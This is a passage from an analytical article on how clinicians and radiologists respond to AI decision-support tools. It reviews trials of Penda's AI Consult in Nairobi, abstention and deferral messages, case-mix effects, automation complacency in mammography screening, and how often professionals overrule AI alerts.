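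There are good reasons for the gap. A green tick means only that the model found nothing serious enough to mention, which is much weaker than agreeing on one of two answers. The model also reads only what the clinician has typed. If she doesn't ask about a symptom, neither of them can take it into account, so their errors overlap, which the invented example ruled out. With mammograms, by contrast, the software and the radiologist each examine the image directly. The ratings are also noisy, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

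### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits from January to April 2025 (the two groups in their table add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 doctors rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

During the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking a history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Based on the study's figures, diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

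The software alone did not achieve this. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, and could have been zero. The larger effects came after Penda got respected colleagues to coach the clinicians, tracked how each clinician responded to red alerts, and told them how they ranked against their peers.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

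### No clear change for patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed 9,347 patients who visited between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted.

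Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The notes improved again. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. The panel also rated 92% of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not change detectably.

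The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found better records, and neither found a significant difference in patient outcomes. The question is why fewer errors in the records did not lead to fewer failed treatments.

Part of the explanation is that the trial was too small to detect a modest fall in treatment failures. Failures were rare, and Agweyu and colleagues had recruited only enough patients to detect a fall by half, from 2% to 1%. If the 13% reduction in treatment errors led to 13% fewer failures, detecting that would take roughly 130,000 patients under the trial's planning assumptions. The result is compatible with a benefit of that size and also with no benefit.

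The ratings may also overstate how much care improved. Both panels judged visits from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the first study, the typical note had grown to 600 characters in the AI group, against 490 in the other group. A clinician who examined the patient properly but wrote little down would look worse than one who did the same and recorded it. Some of the improvement is probably real, since clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong medicines, but it is hard to separate better care from better documentation using written records alone.

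Patients' recovery also depends on much besides the consultation. Many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, and some patients can't afford the treatment or don't complete it. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

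Finally, the trial tested the tool under less favourable conditions than the first study. The researchers added no incentives to use it, whereas Penda had coached and ranked its clinicians during the main period of the first study. The trial also began in the same network four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult until shortly before. Anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

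### Predicting the disagreement

A disagreement prompt can't appear until the doctor has recorded a finding, and some hospitals may want to know earlier where the doctor and the model are likely to differ. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) presents software that estimates this in advance. Besides the diagnostic model, one model predicts whether the radiologist will disagree, and others assess how clinically important the finding is and how good the prediction is likely to be. The results determine how the software presents the advice.

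They tested the idea on records from a chest X-ray tool already in use, where radiologists disagreed with the model in 6.5% of cases on average. They estimated that their design would reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements on urgent findings got a second reading. They concluded that the design could balance risk and workload adequately if the software raised fewer false alarms about disagreement.

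That condition is hard to meet because disagreement is rare. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of disagreements and wrongly flags 10% of agreements. Among 1,000 X-rays with 65 disagreements, it would flag 52 correctly and about 94 incorrectly, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false. If the radiologist saw a flag before reading the X-ray, her first reading would also no longer be independent. A hospital could avoid this by hiding the flags from her and using them only to choose which of her finished reports a colleague should check.

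## Do people judge as carefully when no advice appears?

Hiding advice, dividing cases and prompting only on disagreement all leave the professional to judge some cases without help. Each design relies on her judging those cases at least as well as she would in a hospital without the software, and simulations mostly assume that she will.

Systems differ in what they show the professional on an unflagged case. The screen may carry a message that the model has abstained, which gives no opinion about the patient. It may be blank because the model's score fell below the alert threshold, and the meaning of that blank depends on the hospital's rule. Or it may show a mark that the case is normal, such as the green tick in Penda's clinics or the "normal" tag in German breast screening. This mark is advice, but unlike an alert, it calls for no action beyond moving on to the next patient.

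### "The model defers to you"

Jabbour and colleagues tested the abstention message directly. In an online survey, 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states each assessed nine patients. They assessed the first three without the model's predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the predictions and 134 to see a version that hid the bad ones. Clinicians rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had each contributed to the patient's breathing trouble, then chose treatments.

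The researchers picked by hand which predictions the software would hide, rather than building a rule for spotting unreliable ones. They chose 28 of the model's 135 predictions, on which its average accuracy was 10%. Picking by hand let them study how people react to an abstention without also testing how well software can choose when to abstain. The table covers only those 28 predictions.

| | No software | Bad advice shown | "The model defers to you" |
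|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition absent but treated | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Bad advice significantly lowered accuracy and led to significantly more false diagnoses and needless treatments. With the message instead, accuracy did not differ significantly from the unaided level. Compared with no software, missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by a relative 35%, which was statistically significant.

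Clinicians who saw the message therefore made a different mix of errors, with more misses and fewer false diagnoses. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether they judged worse or only became more reluctant to make a diagnosis. It measures how well someone separates patients who have a condition from those who don't:

*d′* = *z*(share of sick patients diagnosed) − *z*(share of healthy patients diagnosed).

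*z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Without software, clinicians diagnosed 61% of patients who had the condition and 27% of those who did not, which gives *d′* = 0.28 + 0.61 = 0.89. With the message, the shares were 54% and 21%, which gives *d′* = 0.10 + 0.81 = 0.91. With bad advice, *d′* fell to 0.33. These figures are rough because they come from the study's averages, but they suggest that clinicians who saw the message told sick from healthy as well as they did without software, and that they wanted more evidence before diagnosing.

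Treatment decisions fit this account less well. Missed treatments rose, but needless ones stayed about level, at 40% against 38%, although greater reluctance should have reduced them.

### Why a neutral message might not be neutral

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. The researchers tried to prevent this with a compulsory question, which clinicians could pass only by choosing the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But people can answer correctly and still feel reassured when the message appears. When patients had the condition, clinicians missed it about as often after seeing the message (46%) as after seeing the model's mostly wrong scores (44%).

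Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. The software hid the score for one condition but usually left the scores for others on the screen. A clinician who saw a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may have settled on pneumonia and looked no further.

The researchers also suggest that the message made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. This looks like the weakest of the three explanations. Average difficulty ratings rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, and if slow thinking caused errors in general, false diagnoses should also have risen.

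The other two explanations both predict fewer diagnoses of the hidden condition, so this study can't tell them apart. A version that hid all three scores for a patient would help, because no other condition would then compete for attention.

If clinicians read an abstention as reassurance, the mistake could be worse in a hospital than in this study. Jabbour and colleagues hid predictions because they were wrong, so the message gave no information about the patient. Most real systems would hide predictions because the model is unsure. In the earlier pneumonia example, a score of 0.5 was substantial evidence of illness, so a doctor who learns that the model was unsure should suspect pneumonia more, at least until she has looked at the image.

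The size of the effect is uncertain. The cases without software always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from later cases. Only the comparison between the two versions of the software was randomized. In that comparison, hiding bad advice halved false diagnoses but did not reduce missed ones. When they saw bad advice, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training, lost 21 points of accuracy, compared with 6 for physicians. Both groups missed more diagnoses with the message than without software, but the study was too small to test the groups separately.

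Hiding bad advice still gave the highest accuracy overall. On the 107 predictions that the model got mostly right, clinicians' accuracy was 80% without software, 85% with all the advice and 86% when the software hid the bad predictions. Weighting both sets by their number of predictions gives roughly 77% unaided, 79% with all the advice and 81% with the bad advice hidden. A real rule for abstaining would improve accuracy less, because this one hid almost exactly the predictions that should be hidden.

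### How much the message should reveal

In 2022, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues studied what to tell people when a model defers to them. Participants decided whether an animal was present in photographs from cameras that conservationists leave in the wild. The researchers varied whether participants learned that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction anyway. Participants did best when they learned about the deferral without seeing the prediction. Those who saw the prediction tended to move towards it, even though the model had deferred on these photographs because its answers were unreliable.

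Here the announcement improved people's judgment. The task had only one yes-or-no question, so the software showed either all its advice on a photograph or none. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, clinicians usually saw part of the advice. This difference somewhat supports the availability explanation, though the participants, images and stakes also differed.

Telling the doctor that the model was unsure and that half of such patients turn out to have pneumonia might prevent misreading, but it would also reveal nearly everything the hidden score contained. People in Bondi and colleagues' experiment did worse when they saw the prediction.

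### When the cases passed on look alike

A hospital that divides cases between a model and a doctor doesn't need an abstention message, because every case in the doctor's queue is one the model left to her. The model still affects her by changing the mix of cases she sees.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first examined which cases three existing methods pass on. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class, pneumothorax (collapsed lung). When set to pass on about 10% of all X-rays, the methods passed on 38% to 48% of the rarer class. If pneumothorax is as common in new X-rays as in training, it would make up about 12% to 16% of the X-rays passed to the doctor.

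The researchers made the queue far more lopsided in a task where people sort photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". They removed most images of one kind from the training data, and that kind then made up about 90% of the queue under two of the methods and 67% under the third.

They then tested whether an uneven mix of cases affects people's judgments. They recruited 300 people online and kept 226 after excluding those who had repeatedly left the experiment's browser tab. Each person classified 150 galaxies and got no feedback. Half of the galaxies were smooth for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. All three groups saw images from the same two pools.

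Participants classified each type of galaxy less accurately when it was more common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 79% of the time when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. The averages imply the same pattern for non-smooth galaxies, with about 78% correct when half of the images were non-smooth and 65% when 90% were. Overall accuracy was 75% when the two types were equally common and about 65% in the other two groups.

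People seem to have spread their answers more evenly than the images warranted. At these rates, the group with 90% non-smooth galaxies called only about 60% of them non-smooth. Pesenti and colleagues compare this with the test-taker's effect, in which a student who has answered B several times in a row starts to doubt the next B. In the lopsided groups, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers.

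That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. When someone gives the same answer many times in a row, it is usually the common answer, so the change that ends the run is usually to the rare one. Most such changes will be wrong simply because most images are of the common kind. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

The drop in accuracy is much clearer than its cause, and it's large enough to matter. In the invented example, dividing the cases between the doctor and the model produced 910 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the model alone. If the doctor's accuracy on her 400 cases fell by ten points, the total would drop to 870. But the participants couldn't know what mix of galaxies to expect, whereas a radiologist knows that most mammograms are normal. The researchers suggest telling people that the cases they receive may be uneven, which would be easy for a hospital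 to do.

### Reliance on a silent alarm

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when no alarm sounds. A person can do a lot of one and little of the other. The radiologists in the German screening study rejected about half of the alerts they saw, but we can't infer from this how far they trusted the software when it raised none.

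Frequent false alarms give people reason to comply less with the software's alerts, while frequent misses give them reason to rely less on its silence. In screening, radiologists learn about false alarms much sooner than missed cancers, so they have reason to comply less before they have reason to rely less. When a woman goes for further tests after a false alert, the clinic usually knows within a couple of weeks that she doesn't have cancer. If the software stays silent and the radiologist misses a cancer, they may not find out until the patient develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

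Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) call the resulting attitude automation complacency, in which a person wrongly assumes that a system is working properly and stops watching for problems. They consider it partly learned carelessness and conclude that experts are no better protected than amateurs.

The clearest test of reliance comes from older mammography software. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on an image, so it gives no advice about the spots it leaves unmarked. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the software had failed to mark the right place for an unusually large share of those cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without marks. The readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers it had not marked correctly.

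The test exaggerates the problem compared with ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many cancers the software missed. It also compared two different groups of readers. Still, the readers with the software saw the same images and could have found those cancers unaided.

An eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe in 2012 suggests how this happens. They asked 47 untrained people to look for targets hidden in visual noise, and gave some of them software that marked three-quarters of the targets. People with the software missed unmarked targets more often than people without it in one version of the task, but not in another. In both versions, they looked at a smaller part of the image.

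A safety net avoids some of this, because the radiologist reads the whole mammogram before any mark can appear. But she still knows that the software will check her work, and might search less thoroughly because of it.

### Looking for something rare

Even without software, people stop searching sooner and miss more targets when targets are rare, at about 10% of cases or fewer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues cite evidence of it from laboratories, simulated airport security and mammography.

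In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

Dividing or sorting mammograms changes how rare cancer is in each group. If the software removes the mammograms it rates as normal with high confidence, cancer is more common among those the radiologist still reads, and the prevalence effect predicts that she will find more of the cancers and also recall more healthy women. In the Spanish AITIC trial, both detection and recall rates rose with ordinary mammography, although the software's advice could also explain the increases. If the radiologist also reads the confident normals in a separate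 batch, the prevalence effect predicts that she will miss more of the few cancers there.

Participants in the galaxy experiment did the opposite and gave the rare answer too readily. The difference probably comes from what people expected. The radiologists knew from experience that cancer was rare and required strong evidence before reporting it. The galaxy participants probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. In both cases people judged an image partly by how often they expected each answer, so software that changes the mix of cases can affect their judgment even when it shows no advice on a particular case.

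### The "normal" tag in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* shows how radiologists in routine German screening treat examinations that AI has tagged as normal. The AI viewer could display these examinations one after another for faster reading.

Radiologists read mammograms tagged normal faster than the others. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified and 99 seconds for those that exceeded the safety-net threshold. But the researchers could measure times only in the AI viewer, so they have no figures for the same kinds of mammogram without a tag. Radiologists would probably spend less time on the mammograms tagged normal anyway, because the software gives that tag to ones that look unremarkable.

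Reading normal-tagged examinations somewhat faster would also be sensible. Across both groups, radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 normal-tagged examinations, or about one in 5,800, compared with about one in 160 in the whole study. A radiologist with limited time should spend more of it on the other mammograms, but she might cut her attention to the normal-tagged ones by more than the tag justifies.

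A better test is to compare what happened to normal-tagged examinations in the two groups.

| Normal-tagged examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference, per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

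Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. We would expect such a shortfall if the tag made them less careful. But less careful readers should also have raised fewer suspicions, and these radiologists sent just as many of these women to a consensus conference and recalled slightly more of them. The researchers suggest that the tag may have prevented some false recalls because radiologists trusted it, but these unadjusted figures show no sign of that.

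The comparison does not settle the matter. The numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in fifteen. The control group is also flawed. Radiologists could see the tag before choosing a viewer, so some who read a normal-tagged examination in their usual software may already have known about the tag. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged mammogram may also have switched to her usual software, which had better zoom, before submitting her report. If that happened often, it would have moved cancers into the control group even if no one had missed any.

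For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. If the tag made that radiologist careless, the other may have caught what she missed, so a real change in how individuals read might not show up in the figures.

The more basic problem is that the table counts only detected cancers. If the control group happened to include more women with cancer, its radiologists would have found more without being any more careful. Researchers would need to compare the number of interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening, between the two groups among women with a normal tag. They would then need to review the original mammograms to see which of these cancers were already visible. The PRAIM team's planned follow-up could make this possible. The Swedish MASAI trial counted interval cancers and found no increase with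 AI support, but it tested a whole screening programme, so it can't isolate the effect of a reassuring label.

Even if the tag did cause the whole shortfall, it would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, compared with the 204 they found after accepting an alert. The benefit of reading these mammograms was also small. At the average of 39 seconds each, reading all 154,891 once would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read them, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate 15% lower. That estimate leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

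Software could easily provide a cleaner test by hiding the tag on a random tenth of the examinations that qualify for it. Radiologists would then read some unremarkable mammograms with the tag and some without, and the differences in reading times and cancers found would measure the tag's effect.

### Clinicians who needed fewer warnings

In Penda's clinics in Nairobi, people's first attempts seemed to get better with disagreement prompts. If the prompts had made people careless from the start, because they expected the software to catch their mistakes, those attempts should have got worse.

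Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the software's first check of any part of the notes came back red. Among clinicians with AI Consult, this share fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end. Among the other clinicians, for whom the software ran the same checks silently, it stayed between 45% and 50%. For treatment decisions alone, the fall was about 10 to 15 percentage points. The researchers conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared.

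The silent checks rule out some other explanations. Penda adjusted the alert thresholds during the first month, and the mix of patients probably changed over the ten weeks. Either could have reduced red alerts, but both should have affected the two groups alike. The fall also appeared when the researchers looked only at the patient's history, which clinicians record early in the visit. So history alerts that improved diagnoses and treatments later in the same visit can't fully explain the fall.

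Other explanations are harder to dismiss. The clinicians may have learned from Penda's coaching and rankings rather than from the alerts themselves.

The clinicians may also have learned to write better notes without treating patients any differently. A clinician who had always taken the patient's temperature but seldom recorded it could avoid a red alert by typing it in. Notes in the AI group did become longer than those in the other group. Because of when the checks ran, someone who learned to finish each field before moving on would also get fewer red alerts on the first check.

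Independent doctors found fewer errors in the AI group's notes, which suggests that more than record-keeping improved. But they rated the notes after clinicians had seen the alerts and made changes, so the ratings don't show how good the first attempts were.

The researchers also tracked how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, and not everyone improved. The rate fell from 20% of visits to zero among the clinicians who did this least often, but rose towards the end among those who did it most often. The researchers suspect that the latter group had disengaged from the tool.

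Clinicians also showed little sign of complacency when the software had checked the notes only a few times. Those with and without access to AI Consult spent about the same time with the patient, and GPT-4.1, which rated all the notes, found treatment errors about equally often in the two groups. This isn't quite a comparison of visits without alerts, because the count includes checks of every colour and depends on how often a clinician revises the notes. Staff safety reports are too few to add much. In three of the seven cases reported in the AI group, the software had failed to suggest a safer course. In one of the three, a clinician prescribed a drug unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. We can't tell from the reports whether a clinician without the software would have been more careful.

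Penda's clinicians see a red alert within seconds of making a mistake, with text explaining the reason for the alert, and they see another if they repeat the mistake. The German radiologists usually get no feedback when they read a normal-tagged mammogram too quickly.

Penda could find out whether the learning lasts by switching off the alerts for some clinicians who had used them for months. The software would keep checking their notes silently, as it did for the comparison group, and Penda could see whether the share of red results rose again. The share might also stay low because clinicians had only learned to write notes that avoid red results, so independent doctors would need to observe some consultations too.

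## Do people overrule advice that appears only sometimes?

When advice appears only rarely, there are reasons to expect both that professionals will find it hard to overrule and that they will resist it.

The first prediction is that people overrule advice less often when it is rare. A doctor who sees an alert once a week hasn't got used to dismissing alerts, and she may assume that the hospital interrupts her only when it matters. Noti and Chen's participants moved more than twice as far towards the algorithm's estimate when it appeared on some cases as when it appeared on every case.

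The second prediction rests on the fact that a disagreement prompt reaches the doctor after she has recorded a finding, so accepting it means admitting a mistake. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software for detecting bleeding in the brain. Of these, 33 agreed that they trusted it when it matched their own interpretation, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Some of this caution is reasonable. In the first invented example, the model was right in 98% of cases where it agreed with the doctor and 61% where it disagreed. False alarms probably added to the distrust, since only 12 of the 65 thought them rare enough to be acceptable.

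A safety net with a high threshold produces alerts that are rare and contradict the professional, so the opposing effects of rarity and contradiction both occur in the same study.

### Overruling often and overruling well

Counting refusals does not show whether professionals refuse the advice that should be refused. Two doctors could each reject half of the 220 disagreement prompts in the first invented example but differ in how often they were right to do so.

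| | Correct prompts accepted | Wrong prompts accepted | Prompts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 90 of 135 | 20 of 85 | 110 | 920 |
| Second doctor | 60 of 135 | 50 of 85 | 110 | 860 |

The refusal rate also depends on the display. If the first doctor saw the model's finding on all 1,000 cases and behaved the same way, her final answer would match the model's in 890 of them, so she would seem to overrule it 11% of the time instead of 50%. A fair comparison between an always-on display and a disagreement prompt has to count only the cases where the doctor and the model initially disagreed.

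*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks made by older mammography software. They still found 19.5% more cancers with its help, 49 instead of 41. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, about the same proportional increase. US Food and Drug Administration rules required radiologists to read the images before they saw any marks. Most marks were false, so accepting half of them would have sent many healthy women for further tests.

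### A thousand red alerts in Nairobi

Agweyu and colleagues looked at how often clinicians complied with alerts and how well they responded to them. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts from AI Consult, the safety net in Penda's clinics.

| Question | Answer | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely | 494 |
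| | Mostly | 424 |
| | Neutral | 40 |
| | Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| | Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully | 195 |
| | Partly | 573 |
| | No | 232 |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes | 284 |
| | No | 716 |

Clinicians refused 23.2% of the advice outright and followed only 19.5% in full, although the panel rated 91.8% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

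The panel rated only 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, so clinicians turned down good advice in at least 150 of their 232 refusals. These totals imply that they followed between 75% and 84% of the good advice at least in part. The totals don't show how often they followed bad advice. They could have followed all 42 pieces that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, or none.

The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified, about three times the number of refusals, so refusals can't account for most of its objections. Even if it objected to every refusal and every case of full compliance, 289 unjustified responses would remain, so it must have objected to at least half of the partial responses. If, more plausibly, it approved of all 195 cases of full compliance, it approved of only 89 of the other 805 responses.

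The most common problem seems to have been following some of the advice and leaving out the rest. AI Consult gives its advice as text, and clinicians could copy parts of it into the notes. A clinician might add the test the software recommended but keep the antibiotic it flagged. A radiologist reading a mammogram, by contrast, has to accept or reject the alert.

The panel may have been too severe. A clinician might ignore advice to order a test because the patient has just said he can't pay for it. If she doesn't write that down, a reviewer will see only an ignored warning. The clinicians also faced no penalty for ignoring an alert.

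This result counts against the strongest version of the second prediction, because most clinicians gave way at least a little when the software contradicted them. But it doesn't test the scarcity prediction, because red alerts were common in Penda's clinics. In Korom and colleagues' earlier study, the software's first check of at least one part of the notes came back red in more than a third of visits.

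### Flags from software and flags from colleagues

ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial in Stockholm, can be used to compare how radiologists treat warnings from software and from colleagues. The trial enrolled 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read every examination. If any of the three flagged it, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman. In 3.4% of examinations, only the AI raised a flag, meaning both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal. Those in the discussion then faced much the same choice as a radiologist who sees a disagreement prompt.

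Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, published in 2025, counted the results for each combination of readers.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
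| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

(The recalls in these rows add up to 1,353, five more than the paper's total.)

After consensus discussion, women flagged only by the AI were recalled about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, but a much larger share of those recalled had cancer. The gap in that share was just as wide when two readers had raised a flag. Recalling 360 women flagged by two radiologists found nine cancers, while recalling 244 flagged by one radiologist and the AI found 61. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 13% of women recalled after a flag from the AI alone had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist.

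Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists relied on the AI less than on each other, and that screening programmes may therefore get less from the software than they could. Their figures are consistent with this, but an unbiased panel could produce the same pattern. Suppose a panel recalls any woman whose chance of cancer looks higher than 2%, whether the AI or a colleague flagged her. Among 100 AI flags, five look very suspicious, with a 22% chance of cancer each, and the other 95 look harmless. Among 100 flags from a colleague, 14 have a 3.4% chance and 86 have a 1% chance. The panel would recall five women from the first group and 14 from the second, and find cancer in 22% and 3.4% of them respectively.

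AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, according to the researchers, the AI's flags may point to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. This doesn't entirely remove the concern about trust, because an alert is most useful when the radiologist sees nothing herself. If she accepts only the alerts she can confirm by eye, she gives no weight to the model's own evidence.

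Following the 1,800 women whom the panel did not recall after a flag from the AI alone would show whether it overruled the AI well. If many of them develop cancer before their next screening, the panel refused too often. The researchers planned to do this analysis after the follow-up period. If the panel had recalled women at the same rate after a flag from the AI alone as after a flag from a single radiologist, it would have made about 180 more recalls, raising the total for the whole trial by 13%. Those extra recalls would probably have found fewer cancers per recall than the 86 recalls the panel chose.

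In the German PRAIM study, radiologists accepted 1,077 of 2,233 prompts, a far higher rate than in Stockholm, although accepting a prompt in PRAIM led only to a consensus conference. The German threshold for alerts was also stricter. About 1.5% of examinations exceeded it, whereas the Stockholm software flagged 5.5%. The German radiologists may have paid more attention because alerts were rare, or accepted more of them because a strict threshold removes the least convincing ones.

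A hospital could separate these explanations by showing some radiologists every alert and others a random third of the same alerts. The alerts would be equally accurate for both groups and differ only in frequency. Noti and Chen came close to this by showing one group advice on random cases, but their participants were recruited online and had no professional judgment to defend.

### What cardiologists say they would do

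Professionals can also respond to a contradiction by looking for more evidence. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their reading of a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart at rest and under strain. The most common answer was to order further tests. Many said they would ask a colleague or recheck the patient's records, and a few said they would do nothing.

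The researchers also asked how confident the cardiologists would need to be in their initial diagnosis to disregard the AI. The average was 69% if they had diagnosed coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65% if the AI had diagnosed it and they had not.

Those thresholds are low if the tool is good. Suppose a cardiologist is 69% sure that a patient has the disease, and a tool that is right 90% of the time finds none. If their errors are independent, the odds on her diagnosis change from 69 : 31 to

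(69 × 0.1) : (31 × 0.9) = 6.9 : 27.9,

which is a chance of about 20%. She should keep to her diagnosis only if she had been more than 90% sure of it. A threshold of 69% suits a tool that is right 69% of the time. The survey asked about AI tools in general, so the cardiologists may well have had a mediocre one in mind.

When the tool contradicted a diagnosis of disease, cardiologists' thresholds were about eight points higher for each extra point of confidence in AI on a five-point scale. In the opposite scenario, the association was smaller and could be due to chance. The higher thresholds are consistent with the calculation, since a more accurate tool should be harder to overrule, though the researchers call the finding paradoxical.

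These answers are stated intentions about hypothetical patients, and clinicians are not always good judges of how software affects them. In the knee-scan experiment that Brown and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians denied that wrong advice had misled them. Mahdavi and colleagues also examined records of 854 patients from a trial of one AI tool, but they measured how often the tool and the clinicians differed, not how the clinicians responded.

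The two differed on 113 of those patients. If every disagreement led to another test, about one patient in eight would have one. The researchers estimate that if false positives rose by one percentage point across the 61,000 stress echocardiograms performed in the UK each year, about 610 patients would have unnecessary investigations, at a total cost of roughly £1.4 million. A hospital that counts only accepted and rejected prompts would miss this expense.

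### What a wrong refusal costs the radiologist

A professional may also follow advice she doubts because of what could happen if she rejects it and is wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied one such consequence, legal liability, by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results.

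| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Agreeing with the software protected the radiologist a little, but jurors were considerably more hostile when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct flag. Bernstein attributes this to a belief that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

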